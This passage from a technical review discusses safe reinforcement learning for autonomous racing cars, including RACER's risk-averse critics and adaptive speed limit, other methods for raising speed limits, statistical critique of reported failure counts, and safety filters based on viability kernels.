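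Another approach is to learn about risk before reaching the real course. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called CARL, which first trains an ensemble of networks in varied simulated settings where failures do no harm. The networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. In an unfamiliar setting, CARL uses them to predict many possible outcomes for each planned sequence of actions. One version scores a plan by the average of the worst half of these outcomes, which is CVaR with RACER's α set to 0.5. The other averages all the outcomes and subtracts a penalty for the predicted probability of a catastrophe.

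In the driving test, a simulated car had to turn right without touching the edges of the road. The program had trained on cars of various widths, and the test included one twice as wide as the widest of these. With this car, only the version with the catastrophe penalty completed the turn, by driving more slowly and swinging wide. The version that used the worst half of outcomes hit the edge nearly every time. Touching the edge ended the run in the test but only reduced the reward in training, so the predicted rewards may have understated how bad a collision would be. With cars similar to those it had trained on, the version with the penalty earned slightly less reward than a planner without extra caution. Zhang and colleagues tested CARL only in simulation.

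RACER's closest predecessor is WCSAC, short for Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, keep reward and safety apart. One critic estimates the average return, and another estimates the distribution of future safety costs as a Gaussian, a bell curve with mean *Q* and variance *V*. The average of the worst fraction then has a simple formula:

$$\text{CVaR} = Q + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V}$$

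In this formula, α is the fraction, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. For the worst tenth, the formula adds 1.755 standard deviations to the mean. The designer sets a limit on this value. A weight on safety automatically rises when the estimate exceeds the limit, making the policy more careful, and falls again when the estimate stays below it.

A bell curve, or Gaussian, fits crashes badly because a run either ends in a crash or does not. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the mean cost is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so the formula puts the average cost of the worst tenth of runs at 63, but it is actually 100. For rarer crashes, the formula can overestimate the cost. If only 2 per cent of runs cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, the worst tenth averages 20, but the formula gives about 27. A Gaussian critic cannot represent a small,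 separate chance of disaster. But Stachowicz and Levine overstate the problem when they write that a Gaussian would ignore such rare failures, since each failure increases the variance.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which introduced this kind of critic, acknowledges that a bell curve (Gaussian) has one peak and light tails, but argues that this matters less when the worst possible loss is a fixed collision penalty. In a longer paper, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), Yang and colleagues accept that the Gaussian critic may underestimate costs and add one that can represent other shapes. Both critics cover only aleatoric uncertainty.

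WCSAC also relies on its critic's risk estimates to set the weight on safety. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if the critic underestimates the risk early in training, this weight stays low and violations follow. That paper instead sets the weight from the costs that actually occur, which corrects for the critic's mistakes, but only after the car has incurred those costs.

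Several newer driving systems combine ensembles with distributional critics in other ways. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the learner uses the critics' disagreement to decide when to ask an expert for advice. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses both kinds of uncertainty to adjust a slack term, which sets how strictly the controller applies its constraints. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) prepares for the worst case over a range of attitudes to risk instead of using a single fixed α. It reports fewer collisions in simulation and on vehicles.

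### When every critic is wrong

RACER's caution comes entirely from its critics' predictions, and the critics can easily share a mistake. If all five critics in the example predicted 10 for certain, the mean, the average of the CVaRs and the CVaR of the mixture would all be 10, even if the car was about to roll over. The critics learn from the same buffer, which contains no evidence against going faster until the first fast crash, so all five may be confident and wrong about 3 m/s. They can also all be wrong because of chance results in the buffer. A car that rolls over in a bend one time in four still has about a 1 in 18 chance of getting through ten times in a row, and critics that fit those ten passes well will all predict almost no risk.

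*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a simulated car that can reach its target by a short route through a hazard or by a longer safe one. A learner that computed CVaR from a single best estimate of the crash probability was unsafe while it had few observations of the hazard. The paper instead uses a credal set, which contains all the crash probabilities consistent with the data. With no observations, this set includes high probabilities, so the car avoided the short route before it had ever crashed there. The simulated map has only a few cells, so it is easy to count the car's visits to each one. A real car's speed, angle and position vary continuously, so no two passes through a bend are the same and visits can't be counted in the same way.

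RACER's entropy term partly addresses this by making speeds above the cap look uncertain even when the critics would otherwise agree. It helps little on unfamiliar ground at speeds the cap already allows. The real RACER car's only inputs are its own motion and the directions to the next two checkpoints, with no camera image. It therefore cannot see a new rock, though it could learn that part of the course is rough after driving there.

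Small ensembles make this worse. Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks for the simulated drone but only five on the real car, because more would have been too slow. They note that small ensembles often give inaccurate uncertainty estimates, and warn that overly optimistic estimates can lead to catastrophic failures.

Estimates that are too pessimistic can stop the car from learning. In the table's example, an error in a single critic lowers an action's estimated value from 10 to 0. The policy then avoids the action, so the car never collects the experience that would correct the critic. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by collecting data with a second policy, which uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost to favour actions that might turn out better than expected. On a real car, trying these actions would sometimes cause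 a crash.

Even a good estimate of the worst tenth of runs does not ensure that a learner can improve them. Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of tightening safety constraints on simulated robots crossing areas full of hazards, including a critic that predicts the distribution of costs and a penalty on its CVaR. As the constraints tightened, the robots' rewards fell to almost nothing, while the worst tenth of runs still had costs at least five times the limit. On some simulated running tasks, several methods kept the worst tenth within the limit and still earned high rewards. The researchers suggest that the results differ because of how often a policy can produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. This is only an association, since at least one method succeeded on every running task and none did on any navigation task.

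RACER relies on slow driving for such safe runs, and Stachowicz and Levine list the need for a safe set of actions as a limitation. Slow driving is a reasonable choice on most ground, but not at the foot of a steep hill of loose soil.

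## Raising the speed limit as the car learns

A car that hits a wall at 6.75 m/s has about seven times the kinetic energy of one that hits it at 2.5 m/s. Several systems therefore start training with a low limit on the speed the policy can command, called an action limit, and raise it as the car improves. The car makes its early mistakes at low speed, and should at least be able to complete a lap by the time it drives fast.

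A limit works from the first training step, whereas a crash penalty has no effect until the car has crashed. *Grow Your Limits* (Smith, Cao and Levine, 2023) compared the two approaches on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. A critic trained to predict falls needed tens of thousands of steps to become useful, and by then the robot had fallen too often. Keeping the joints close to a standing pose reduced falls from the start.

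A limit that never rises holds down the final speed. Smith and colleagues trained a real robot that levelled off at 0.44 m/s under tight fixed limits but reached 0.62 m/s in the same 80,000 steps when the limits widened during training. Researchers still use fixed limits on real cars, however. *ReBound* held its real car to 3.0 m/s but allowed 8 m/s on simulated race circuits.

### Raising the limit on a schedule

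The simplest rule raises the limit with time. Stachowicz and colleagues tried this with FastRLAP on Outdoor-D, a loop of about 60 metres around a building. The limit rose in a straight line from 2.5 to 6.75 m/s:

$$v_{\max}(t) = 2.5 + 4.25\,\frac{t}{T}$$

Here *t* is the training time so far and *T* is how long the whole rise takes. The table compares this run with the earlier one on the same course.

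| | Fixed limit, 4.5 m/s | Rising limit, 2.5 to 6.75 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Best lap (s) | 17.1 | 13.1 |
| Median of last five laps (s) | 22.7 | 23.4 |
| First clean lap (min) | 11.0 | 21.5 |
| Median collisions, last five laps | 0 | 0 |

The best lap was 23 per cent faster, mostly because of the higher final limit. At a steady 4.5 m/s, 60 metres takes 13.3 seconds, so the car with the fixed limit could hardly have matched 13.1 seconds. The researchers did not train a car with a 6.75 m/s limit from the start, so the experiment can't show how much the gradual rise helped.

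The typical laps did not get faster. At least three of the last five took 23.4 seconds or more, nearly 80 per cent longer than the best lap. The car may still have been learning to handle its newest speeds. The first clean lap also came later. This is partly to be expected, because a car at 2.5 m/s covers just over half as much ground per minute as one at 4.5 m/s. Because there was only one run of each kind, chance could also explain some of these differences.

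Stachowicz and colleagues write that the car's low-speed skills carried over to high speed without causing crashes. The only collision figure they give for this run is the median of zero over the last five laps, so two of those laps could still have included collisions.

A schedule raises the limit regardless of how well the car is driving. If the rise took an hour, the limit would go up by 0.07 m/s every minute even if the car crashed on every lap. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) makes a more abrupt change. Its reward first encourages the car to match the speeds of a precomputed racing line, then at a preset training step the target speed jumps to the vehicle's physical maximum. This changes the target speed rather than the limit, but in both cases someone has to guess in advance when the car will be ready.

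### Raising it when the critics are confident

RACER sets its limit from its critics' predictions. The policy requests a speed *a*, and a function called a soft clip squeezes the request into the range from the lowest speed $v^-$ to the current limit $v^+$:

$$\text{softclip}(a, v^-, v^+) = \eta\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\eta}\right) + \mu, \qquad \eta = \frac{v^+-v^-}{2}, \quad \mu = \frac{v^++v^-}{2}$$

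The middle of the range is μ, and η is half its width. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Suppose the range runs from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s, so that μ is 1.5 and η is 1. A request for 1.8 m/s, inside the range, becomes 1.5 + tanh(0.3), or 1.79. A request for 4 m/s, above the limit, becomes 1.5 + tanh(2.5), or 2.49. The table shows what happens to these requests, and to one for exactly 2.5 m/s, when the limit rises to 3.5.

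| Requested speed (m/s) | Command with limit 2.5 | Command with limit 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| 2.5 | 2.26 | 2.48 |
| 4.0 | 2.49 | 3.31 |

The higher limit hardly changes the slow command but adds 0.82 m/s to the fast one. The car therefore keeps the speeds it has learned for slow corners and speeds up mainly where the policy's output was already higher. If the program instead scaled the policy's output to the permitted range, a car that took a bend at 1.5 m/s, the middle of the old range, would suddenly take it at 2 m/s. Stachowicz and Levine describe the soft clip as having minimal effect inside the range, but the effect is larger close to the limit, where an output of 2.5 m/s is reduced to 2.26 m/s.

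The program adjusts the limit using the same objective as for the policy, the average of the worst tenth of predicted returns (CVaR):

$$J(v^+) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha\, Z(s, \text{softclip}(a, v^-, v^+))\big], \qquad v^+ \leftarrow v^+ + \beta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial v^+}$$

Here β is a small step size. Stachowicz and Levine write the objective with a minus sign and say they maximise it. That would push the limit towards worse predicted outcomes, so either the minus sign or "maximise" must be a mistake.

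A made-up example shows how uncertainty holds the limit down:

1. The limit is 2.5 m/s, and the car has driven a lot just below it. The critics agree about these speeds, and with γ at 0.99 they predict about 10 more return for every extra 0.1 m/s on open ground. The limit rises slightly.
2. The car has never driven at 2.7 m/s. The critics disagree about that speed, and the entropy term spreads their predictions further. Their average prediction is 265, but the worst tenth averages only 150, compared with 245 at 2.5 m/s. A higher limit would lower the objective, so the limit stops rising or falls a little.
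3. The car keeps driving near the limit. The new data bring the critics into agreement about these speeds and, because neural networks generalise, about slightly higher ones. When the worst tenth at 2.7 m/s reaches 260, the limit starts to rise again.

In simulation, the limit rose slowly and levelled off near the top, and the car failed much more often early in training without it.

RACER has one speed limit for the whole course, based on an average over states from the buffer. Suppose nine tenths of those states are on open ground, where an extra 1 m/s would add 100 to the worst tenth of returns, and the rest are in a bend, where it would subtract 500. The average change is +40, so the limit rises even though this makes the bend more dangerous. The policy can learn to request a lower speed in the bend, and only then does a higher limit barely affect the command there.

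Kahn and colleagues' planner weighs the risk separately at each moment instead of using a shared speed limit, but it can stay cautious for too long. In tests with a real drone, the version that accounted for uncertainty had fewer crashes but took longer to approach its target speed and ended up below its best possible performance. They suggest that its uncertainty estimates may have stayed too pessimistic, or that it settled into a poor strategy because nothing made it look for a better one.

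### Raising it after clean laps

Hildisch and colleagues raised the speed limit only when their end-to-end learner, which drives without help from a conventional controller, had succeeded at the current one. The limit starts at 1 m/s and rises by 0.5 m/s whenever the car completes three laps in a row without leaving the track, up to a maximum of 7 m/s. Reaching the maximum takes 12 increases and so at least 36 clean laps. On their 41-metre track, these laps would take just under nine minutes if the car always drove at the limit.

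The real car took much longer. After 29 minutes of training it drove consistently at up to 4 m/s, with a best lap of 12.04 seconds. After 82 minutes it reached 7 m/s and a best lap of 9.65 seconds, compared with 10.41 seconds for the best conventional controller. The faster policy left the track four times before it had completed 20 clean test laps, while the slower one never left the track. The researchers did not compare the rule with a fixed speed limit, so the result shows that a car can learn under the rule but not how many failures the rule prevents.

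Three clean laps are a weak test. If each lap is clean with probability *q*, independently of the others, the average number of laps before the car completes three clean ones in a row is

$$\frac{1-q^3}{q^3(1-q)}$$

A car that leaves the track on one lap in five needs about five laps, on average, before its speed limit rises. A car that leaves the track on half its laps needs 14, so the rule delays a bad driver by only a few minutes. If the rule required ten clean laps in a row, the second car would need 2,046 laps.

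### When slow driving does not work

All three rules depend on the car being able to practise safely and usefully at low speed, which it can't do on a steep hill of loose soil. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a four-wheel-drive car can hold a steady speed only on slopes of up to about 22 degrees. On a 25-degree slope it slows at 0.59 m/s² even when its wheels push as hard as the soil allows. To climb a 10-metre slope at that angle, it has to reach the bottom at 3.4 m/s or more. If it arrives at 2.5 m/s, it stops a little over halfway up.

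If the course includes this hill and the limit is 2.5 m/s, the limit never rises under the clean-lap rule, because the car can't complete the laps needed to raise it. A schedule would solve this by raising the limit whether or not the car completes laps. If FastRLAP's limit took an hour to rise, it would pass 3.4 m/s after about 13 minutes. RACER's limit might rise because more speed appears safe on the rest of the course, but its buffer would contain no successful climb from which the critics could learn that speed helps on the hill.

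Driving slowly also doesn't keep a car from sliding on a steep side slope. With the same friction, a car slides down any slope steeper than 22 degrees, even when standing still.

### What slow practice does not teach

Some of what a car learns at low speed stays true at high speed, such as where the walls are and which way the course goes. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* gives the best evidence that driving skill can carry over too. The researchers trained a policy at low speed in simulation, then let it drive faster without more training. On a real car, the policy lapped unfamiliar tracks 12 per cent faster than a human demonstration.

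A car learning to drive fast can still need extra guidance. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2023), in *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained cars on four tracks in the F1TENTH simulator. Cars whose training included the optimal racing line completed significantly more laps at high speed than those trained without it, because they learned to slow down in the corners.

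The need to slow down can also appear suddenly. On the better tyres that Hildisch and colleagues used, a car can take a bend of one metre radius at up to 3.1 m/s. While the limit is 3 m/s, braking for the bend would only reduce its reward. When the limit rises to 3.5 m/s, a car driving at that speed slides and can't turn more tightly than a radius of 1.24 metres, however far it steers. On their more slippery tyres, the same change happens between 2.5 and 3 m/s. The car can complete three clean laps before the increase without any sign of this. RACER's critics may also give no warning if they all extend the same trend from the slower laps.

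### Limits that rise too early

If the limit rises before the car is ready, the car crashes at higher speeds and spends more of its time on short, failed attempts. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning* gives this as one reason learners that discard old data often fail at racing. At high speed they collect mostly failed attempts, from which they learn little about how to succeed. This affects a learner with a replay buffer less because it can still learn from its earlier, slower driving.

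Lowering the speed limit would give the car another chance to practise, but FastRLAP's schedule only raises it, and Hildisch and colleagues describe no way to lower it. Their heading filter loosens by about three degrees after each clean lap and tightens by about three degrees after each boundary violation. If dust made the floor slippery, the filter would tighten after the first violations, but the speed limit would stay the same. RACER's limit can fall, but only after the critics have learned from enough new failures to predict worse outcomes at high speed.

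Smith and colleagues tested a rule that reacts faster. Their robot's limits widen a little at every step, but if a network's prediction of the robot's next state is wrong by more than a set amount, the limits shrink by 10 per cent and start widening again from there. In simulation, with five runs of each version, the robot fell too often for real-world use when the researchers removed the shrinking step. The limits also worked better as a penalty on large movements than as a hard cut-off, which led to even more falls.

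The rule would be harder to use on a fast car. It reacts only after something unexpected has happened, and a car at 6 m/s travels 60 centimetres between commands. A fall delayed the walking robot by five to ten seconds, while a rollover can end a car's training for the day. A large prediction error is also an imperfect sign of danger. A harmless bump would lower the limit the first time the car drove over it, but if the car hit the same wall on every lap, the network would learn to predict the crash and the limit would keep rising.

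## What the RACER experiments found

Stachowicz and Levine ran only one small test of RACER on a real car. They trained a one-tenth-scale car on a figure-eight course for about 20 minutes and compared RACER with an ordinary learner based on SAC.

| | SAC baseline | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | 4 | 2 |
| Failures above 2 m/s | 2 | 0 |
| Final lap time (s) | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Final average speed (m/s) | 2.92 | 3.32 |

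The speeds and lap times imply a course about 17 metres long. RACER's final policy was 14 per cent faster, and the car had half as many failures during training. In the paper's introduction, failures are down "by more than half" and high-speed failures are "almost entirely" gone, but the table shows exactly half as many failures and no high-speed ones.

The baseline's strength is also unclear. It is "Vanilla SAC" in the table but FastRLAP in the text and the learning curves, and FastRLAP adds an ensemble of ten critics and data from a person's slow lap to SAC. The paper doesn't give the baseline's speed limit either. RACER starts with a low limit, so its early failures happen at low speeds whatever the critics predict. A baseline whose limit rose on a schedule, as in FastRLAP's run on Outdoor-D, might also have avoided the two high-speed failures.

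### What six failures can show

Suppose the two methods are equally safe and the cars drove for the same time. Each of the six failures is then equally likely to fall to either method, like a coin toss. The probability that RACER has two or fewer is

$$\frac{\binom{6}{0}+\binom{6}{1}+\binom{6}{2}}{2^6} = \frac{1+6+15}{64} = \frac{22}{64} \approx 34\%$$

If RACER made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in three, and both high-speed failures would occur with the baseline one time in four. At the same two-to-one ratio, the counts would have to reach 10 against 20 before chance would produce a split at least that favourable less than one time in twenty.

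Even this calculation understates the uncertainty, because it treats failures as independent. Some training runs go badly from the start and produce many failures. SAC averaged 287 failures in the flat simulation. If failures were independent, the standard deviation across runs would be about 17, but it was 35. Stachowicz and Levine report no repeat runs on the real car, so it is unknown how much its failure count varies.

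The speed difference has the same weakness. In the flat simulation, final speeds had a standard deviation of 9 per cent between RACER runs and 5 per cent between SAC runs. If real runs vary as much, two single runs would differ by 14 per cent or more by chance about one time in five. The test shows that RACER can learn to drive a real car fast with few failures, but evidence that it outperforms SAC has to come from the simulations.

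### Rollovers in simulation

The simulated car has four-wheel drive and a working suspension. Each time it reaches its goal, the program picks a new goal nearby at random, so the car can't memorise a course. Each method was trained five times for 250,000 steps on flat and on bumpy ground. The table gives the average number of rollovers during training and the average speed at the end, with standard deviations.

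| Method | Failures, flat | Speed, flat (m/s) | Failures, bumpy | Speed, bumpy (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | 69 ± 4 | 6.81 ± 0.64 | 100 ± 9 | 4.59 ± 0.30 |
| SAC | 287 ± 35 | 5.87 ± 0.31 | 363 ± 56 | 4.23 ± 0.23 |
| Constrained SAC | 273 ± 39 | 5.93 ± 0.44 | 315 ± 14 | 4.24 ± 0.21 |
| Safety critic | 245 ± 34 | 5.91 ± 0.73 | 265 ± 86 | 3.99 ± 0.34 |
| WCSAC | 253 ± 71 | 2.33 ± 3.03 | 445 ± 59 | 3.85 ± 1.35 |
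| MPPI (extrapolated) | 1,000 ± 275 | 4.21 ± 0.07 | 2,570 ± 920 | 3.60 ± 0.08 |
| PPO | 2,750 ± 812 | 2.55 ± 0.09 | 16,000 ± 4,000 | 1.79 ± 0.44 |

RACER rolled the car about a quarter as often as SAC on both surfaces. The next-best method, the safety critic, had more than two and a half times as many failures as RACER. These gaps are far larger than the variation between runs, so RACER almost certainly reduces rollovers in this simulator.

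The evidence on speed is weaker. RACER's final policies were 16 per cent faster than SAC's on flat ground and 9 per cent on bumpy ground. If the two methods were equally fast, a standard t-test on the published figures gives about a 3 per cent chance of a gap this large on flat ground and 7 per cent on bumpy ground.

Some of the methods compared with RACER were at a disadvantage. The safety critic learns to predict failures and rejects actions that look too risky. Its designers intended it to learn from unsafe driving first, but here it had no such data and had to learn while the car practised. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that this may have made it less accurate. Constrained SAC adjusts its failure penalty to hold failures at a chosen rate, so a lower target might have reduced them.

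WCSAC's training was unstable. On flat ground its final speed averaged 2.33 m/s with a standard deviation of 3.03, so some runs must have produced a much faster policy than others. The average is therefore weak evidence on whether its bell-curve critic was the problem.

MPPI, a planner that tries many random command sequences on a learned model of the car, had about 100 failures on flat ground and 257 on bumpy ground in 25,000 steps. Stachowicz and Levine scaled these counts up. PPO, a widely used method that discards old data, rolled the car about once every 16 steps on bumpy ground. They included PPO for completeness and did not expect it to do well with so little driving.

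The RACER paper reports far fewer failures than every baseline, which is true of the driving tasks but not of a third task, in which a simulated two-legged runner had to stay upright. RACER averaged 11 failures there, compared with 152 for SAC, 14 for WCSAC and 1 for MPPI, though WCSAC's runner barely moved. The table lists the same speed and standard deviation for RACER and MPPI, 9.61 ± 1.17, which is almost certainly a copying error, so it can't show which was faster.

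In one simulated drive, the RACER policy also avoided a likely rollover. As soon as the critics predicted the danger, the policy steered downhill, in the direction of the roll, as expert off-road drivers do, whereas HOUND's guard only straightens the wheels. The researchers chose this drive as an illustration and don't report how often such steering prevented a rollover.

### Which parts reduced the failures

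Stachowicz and Levine removed, in turn, RACER's handling of epistemic uncertainty and its speed limit, which rises as the critics' uncertainty falls.

| Version | Failures, flat | Speed, flat (m/s) | Failures, bumpy | Speed, bumpy (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RACER | 69 ± 4 | 6.81 ± 0.64 | 100 ± 9 | 4.59 ± 0.30 |
| No epistemic uncertainty | 122 ± 17 | 6.10 ± 0.41 | 165 ± 29 | 4.60 ± 0.36 |
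| No adaptive limit | 108 ± 9 | 6.92 ± 0.46 | 152 ± 35 | 4.67 ± 0.13 |

Failures rose by 52 to 77 per cent when either part was missing. Both reduced versions still had fewer than half as many failures as SAC, so much of the improvement must come from the parts they share, chiefly the critic with bins and training on the worst tenth of outcomes.

The first ablation seems to remove the ensemble and the entropy term together, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The researchers write that removing them also lowers the final speed. This happened on flat ground, but on bumpy ground the speeds were practically the same, 4.60 and 4.59 m/s.

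The car failed more often without the adaptive limit, and the extra failures came early in training, as it learned to drive fast sooner. On a real car, these would be among the most expensive failures, because the policy is still poor and nothing limits its speed.

The researchers also tried six values of α, from 0 to 0.99, where higher values make the policy more cautious. At 0.9 the car was faster than at 0 and had far fewer failures. At 0.95 and above it was even safer but much slower. The useful range is therefore wide but ends abruptly just above the value they recommend. Finding that point took many simulated training runs, and on a real car each value tested would require another run with its own crashes.

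### Whether fewer crashes make a faster driver

Stachowicz and Levine conclude that fewer failures during training lead to better final policies. They attribute this to rollovers taking up some of the critic's capacity and disturbing its estimates, especially when the critic minimises squared error.

In the RACER ablations, removing the adaptive limit raised failures from 69 to 108 on flat ground and from 100 to 152 on bumpy ground, yet the average final speed was slightly higher on both. The speed differences are well within the variation between runs, so the extra failures most likely had little or no effect on final speed.

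The flat-ground results for the two reduced versions support the same point. The versions had similar numbers of failures, 108 and 122, but their final speeds were 6.92 and 6.10 m/s. If they were equally fast, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The 14 extra rollovers probably weren't what slowed the version without epistemic uncertainty.

Every version of RACER had far fewer failures than SAC and a higher average final speed. Failures might affect final speed only when there are hundreds of them. But RACER differs from SAC in other ways that could make it faster, and a better critic could both reduce rollovers and increase speed without one causing the other.

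One such difference is the bins. *Stop Regressing* (2024) replaced squared error with a loss for critics with bins, called cross-entropy, and found large improvements on a wide variety of tasks. It attributes them to richer internal representations and better handling of noise and of targets that keep changing. RACER's main critic loss is nearly the same thing, because

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \underbrace{-\sum_k p_k\log q_k}_{\text{cross-entropy}} - \mathcal{H}(p)$$

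and the last term, the entropy of the target, does not depend on the critic's prediction *q*. Minimising one therefore minimises the other. This explanation overlaps with the one from Stachowicz and Levine, since both blame squared error. They differ on what would happen if the number of crashes stayed the same. If the loss is responsible, a critic with bins should still learn a faster policy.

Randomness may also have made the SAC-based learners slower. They deliberately take random actions during training, while RACER's published losses contain no bonus for randomness. A car that may swerve unexpectedly has to stay further from its limit. The paper measures final speed as the average at the end of training, so if the SAC policies were still choosing actions at random then, this alone could have slowed them.

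Driving time lost to rollovers explains little, because even if each rollover in the simulator wasted 50 steps while the car got back up to speed, SAC's 287 rollovers would take up only about 6 per cent of its training, and RACER's 69 about 1 per cent.

The best evidence for the researchers' view is the comparison between α = 0 and α = 0.9. Both settings use critics with bins, and the more cautious one produced fewer failures and a faster policy. But α also changes which actions the policy prefers and what data the car collects, so the crashes are not the only difference. Stachowicz and Levine did not run a direct test, which would keep the method fixed and change only the crashes in the buffer, for example by adding recorded rollovers from another run.

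Results from other learners give little support for a general rule. In *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, a learner that added corrections to a conventional controller had fewer than 1,500 total collisions in simulation, while an ordinary learner had far more. After full training, the two performed almost identically. The conventional controller helped mainly at the start, and the paper suggests it may limit the final policy's performance.

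Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with an ensemble of five models that predict how the robot will move. One version had to keep predicted safety costs within a limit under every model, and the other only on average. Over 25 runs per task, the stricter version stayed within the limit, while the other sometimes exceeded it. Here too, safer training did not improve the final policy, and both versions performed their tasks about equally well.

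### Crashing on purpose

Some researchers have treated crashes as the most useful data a robot can collect. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately crashed a small drone 11,500 times in 20 indoor settings, over about 40 hours of flying. They argue that human demonstrators almost never hit avoidable obstacles, so a drone that learns only from demonstrations has few examples of what to avoid.

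The procedure was simple:

1. The drone picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something.
2. Its accelerometer recorded the moment of impact, and the drone flew back to where it had started and picked another direction.
3. The researchers' program labelled the camera images from the start of each flight as safe and those from just before the impact as unsafe, and ignored the ones in between.
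4. A neural network learned to tell the two kinds of image apart.

The drone steered by running the network on the left part, the whole and the right part of each camera image. If the whole image looked safe, the drone flew forward while turning towards the safer side. Otherwise, it stopped and turned until the way ahead looked clear.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the drone in six places, two of which appeared in its network's training data. It flew between 1.9 and 9 times as far before a collision as a drone that steered by estimating distances from the camera image. The largest gap came in a corridor with a glass door, where the distance estimates wrongly indicated a clear path, while the network's training data included crashes into glass. People who flew the drone using only its camera view got further than the network in four of the six places, but the network got further in a plain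 hallway and in the same hallway filled with chairs.

The researchers didn't train a version with fewer crashes, so the results don't show how many of the 11,500 crashes the drone needed. The experiment also differs from learning to race. The drone's protective hull was cheap to replace, so crashes cost very little. The network also only had to sort images into two groups, and about half of the images could be examples of danger. RACER's critic has to predict returns over many seconds from a buffer in which rollovers are rare, and Stachowicz and Levine think this mixture of a few rollovers with other driving data causes trouble.

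The two views are therefore compatible. RACER's critics can learn to predict rollovers only if the training data includes some. Collecting thousands of crashes makes sense on a cheap robot in a padded hull. If someone must repair the car, the learner would have to gain much more from each crash for it to be worthwhile, and nobody has measured how much more.

### Later tests on real cars

Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of the RACER car test. The closest comparison is by Vignola and colleagues, who also tested their method on a remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind some tyres without hitting them hard, and its controller issued new commands 60 times a second. They scored each collision by the kinetic energy the car lost, so a hard impact counted for more than a scrape.

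The researchers again compared a version that had to meet the cost limit under all five models with one that used only the average. Both started with the same 25,000 steps of real driving from a safe but slow policy, which is about seven minutes if recorded at 60 steps a second. Each then trained for 75 short drives, and the researchers repeated the test three times. The stricter version stayed within its cost limit and earned more reward than the starting policy. The other had higher collision costs during training.

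Repeated runs on a real car support one part of RACER, its use of disagreement within an ensemble. These runs do not cover rollovers, training from scratch or the worst tenth of outcomes. The limit applies to the average penalty per drive, so an occasional hard impact is still possible. The method also needs someone to return the car to the start after each drive.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) had already trained a car on a similar task, starting from a cautious policy learned in a simulator. Over five runs, the car earned roughly twice the reward of that policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. The test compared the car only with its starting policy, so it can't show how many collisions the caution prevented.

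Too much caution can also hurt performance. In simulated road driving, *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* reports that its method learned quickly and had the lowest rate of safety violations. Recovery RL, which switches to a recovery policy whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed threshold, was too conservative to do well. RACER had a similar problem when α went above 0.9.

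### What RACER does not guarantee

Stachowicz and Levine aim for RACER to reduce failures enough to get the best final policy, not to guarantee safety. They write that a full-size driverless vehicle would need a true safety constraint. Eliminating failures would probably require more prior knowledge about the task. They think a guarantee on rough ground would require the car to drive very conservatively, because nobody can model its motion there accurately enough.

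RACER's need for a set of safe actions also limits it, because slow driving protects the car only at the beginning of training. In simulation on bumpy ground, the RACER car still rolled over once every 2,500 steps on average across all of training, or about every four minutes at ten steps a second.

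## Stopping unsafe commands before they reach the wheels

RACER makes the policy more cautious and caps the car's speed, but the car will still follow a command that steers it towards a wall. A safety filter checks each command first and replaces it if it looks unsafe. HOUND's guard does this to prevent rollovers. A filter that also prevents collisions usually needs the positions of the walls, and another controller has to take over when the filter rejects a command. The learner's data must also account for the replacement, because the car did not carry out the policy's original command.

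### States from which the car can still avoid a crash

A filter that only checks whether the next command would cause a collision would act too late, because a car can be certain to crash well before it touches anything. An F1TENTH car has a wheelbase of 0.33 m and a maximum steering angle of 0.4 radians (23 degrees), so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.33 / tan 0.4, or 0.78 m. If the car is driving straight at a long wall at constant speed and is less than 0.78 m away, it will hit the wall whatever steering angle the policy commands.

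The supervisor in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, which Evans, Betz and colleagues built for a real F1TENTH car, therefore relies on a viability kernel. This is the set of states from which the car can go on avoiding a crash indefinitely. The researchers divide the track map into a grid with 40 cells per metre in each direction and 41 headings per cell, so each square metre of track contains 65,600 states. A program then finds the kernel before the car drives:

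1. It marks every state on the track as safe.
2. For each safe state, it calculates where each of nine steering angles would take the car in one step.
3. If none of them leads to a state that is still marked safe, it removes the mark.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In symbols, if $F(x)$ is the set of states the car can reach from *x* in one step,

$$K^0 = \text{all states on the track}, \qquad K^{i+1} = \{x \in K^i : F(x)\cap K^i \neq \varnothing\}$$

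The first pass removes states from which every steering angle takes the car off the track in one step, and each later pass extends the check by one step.

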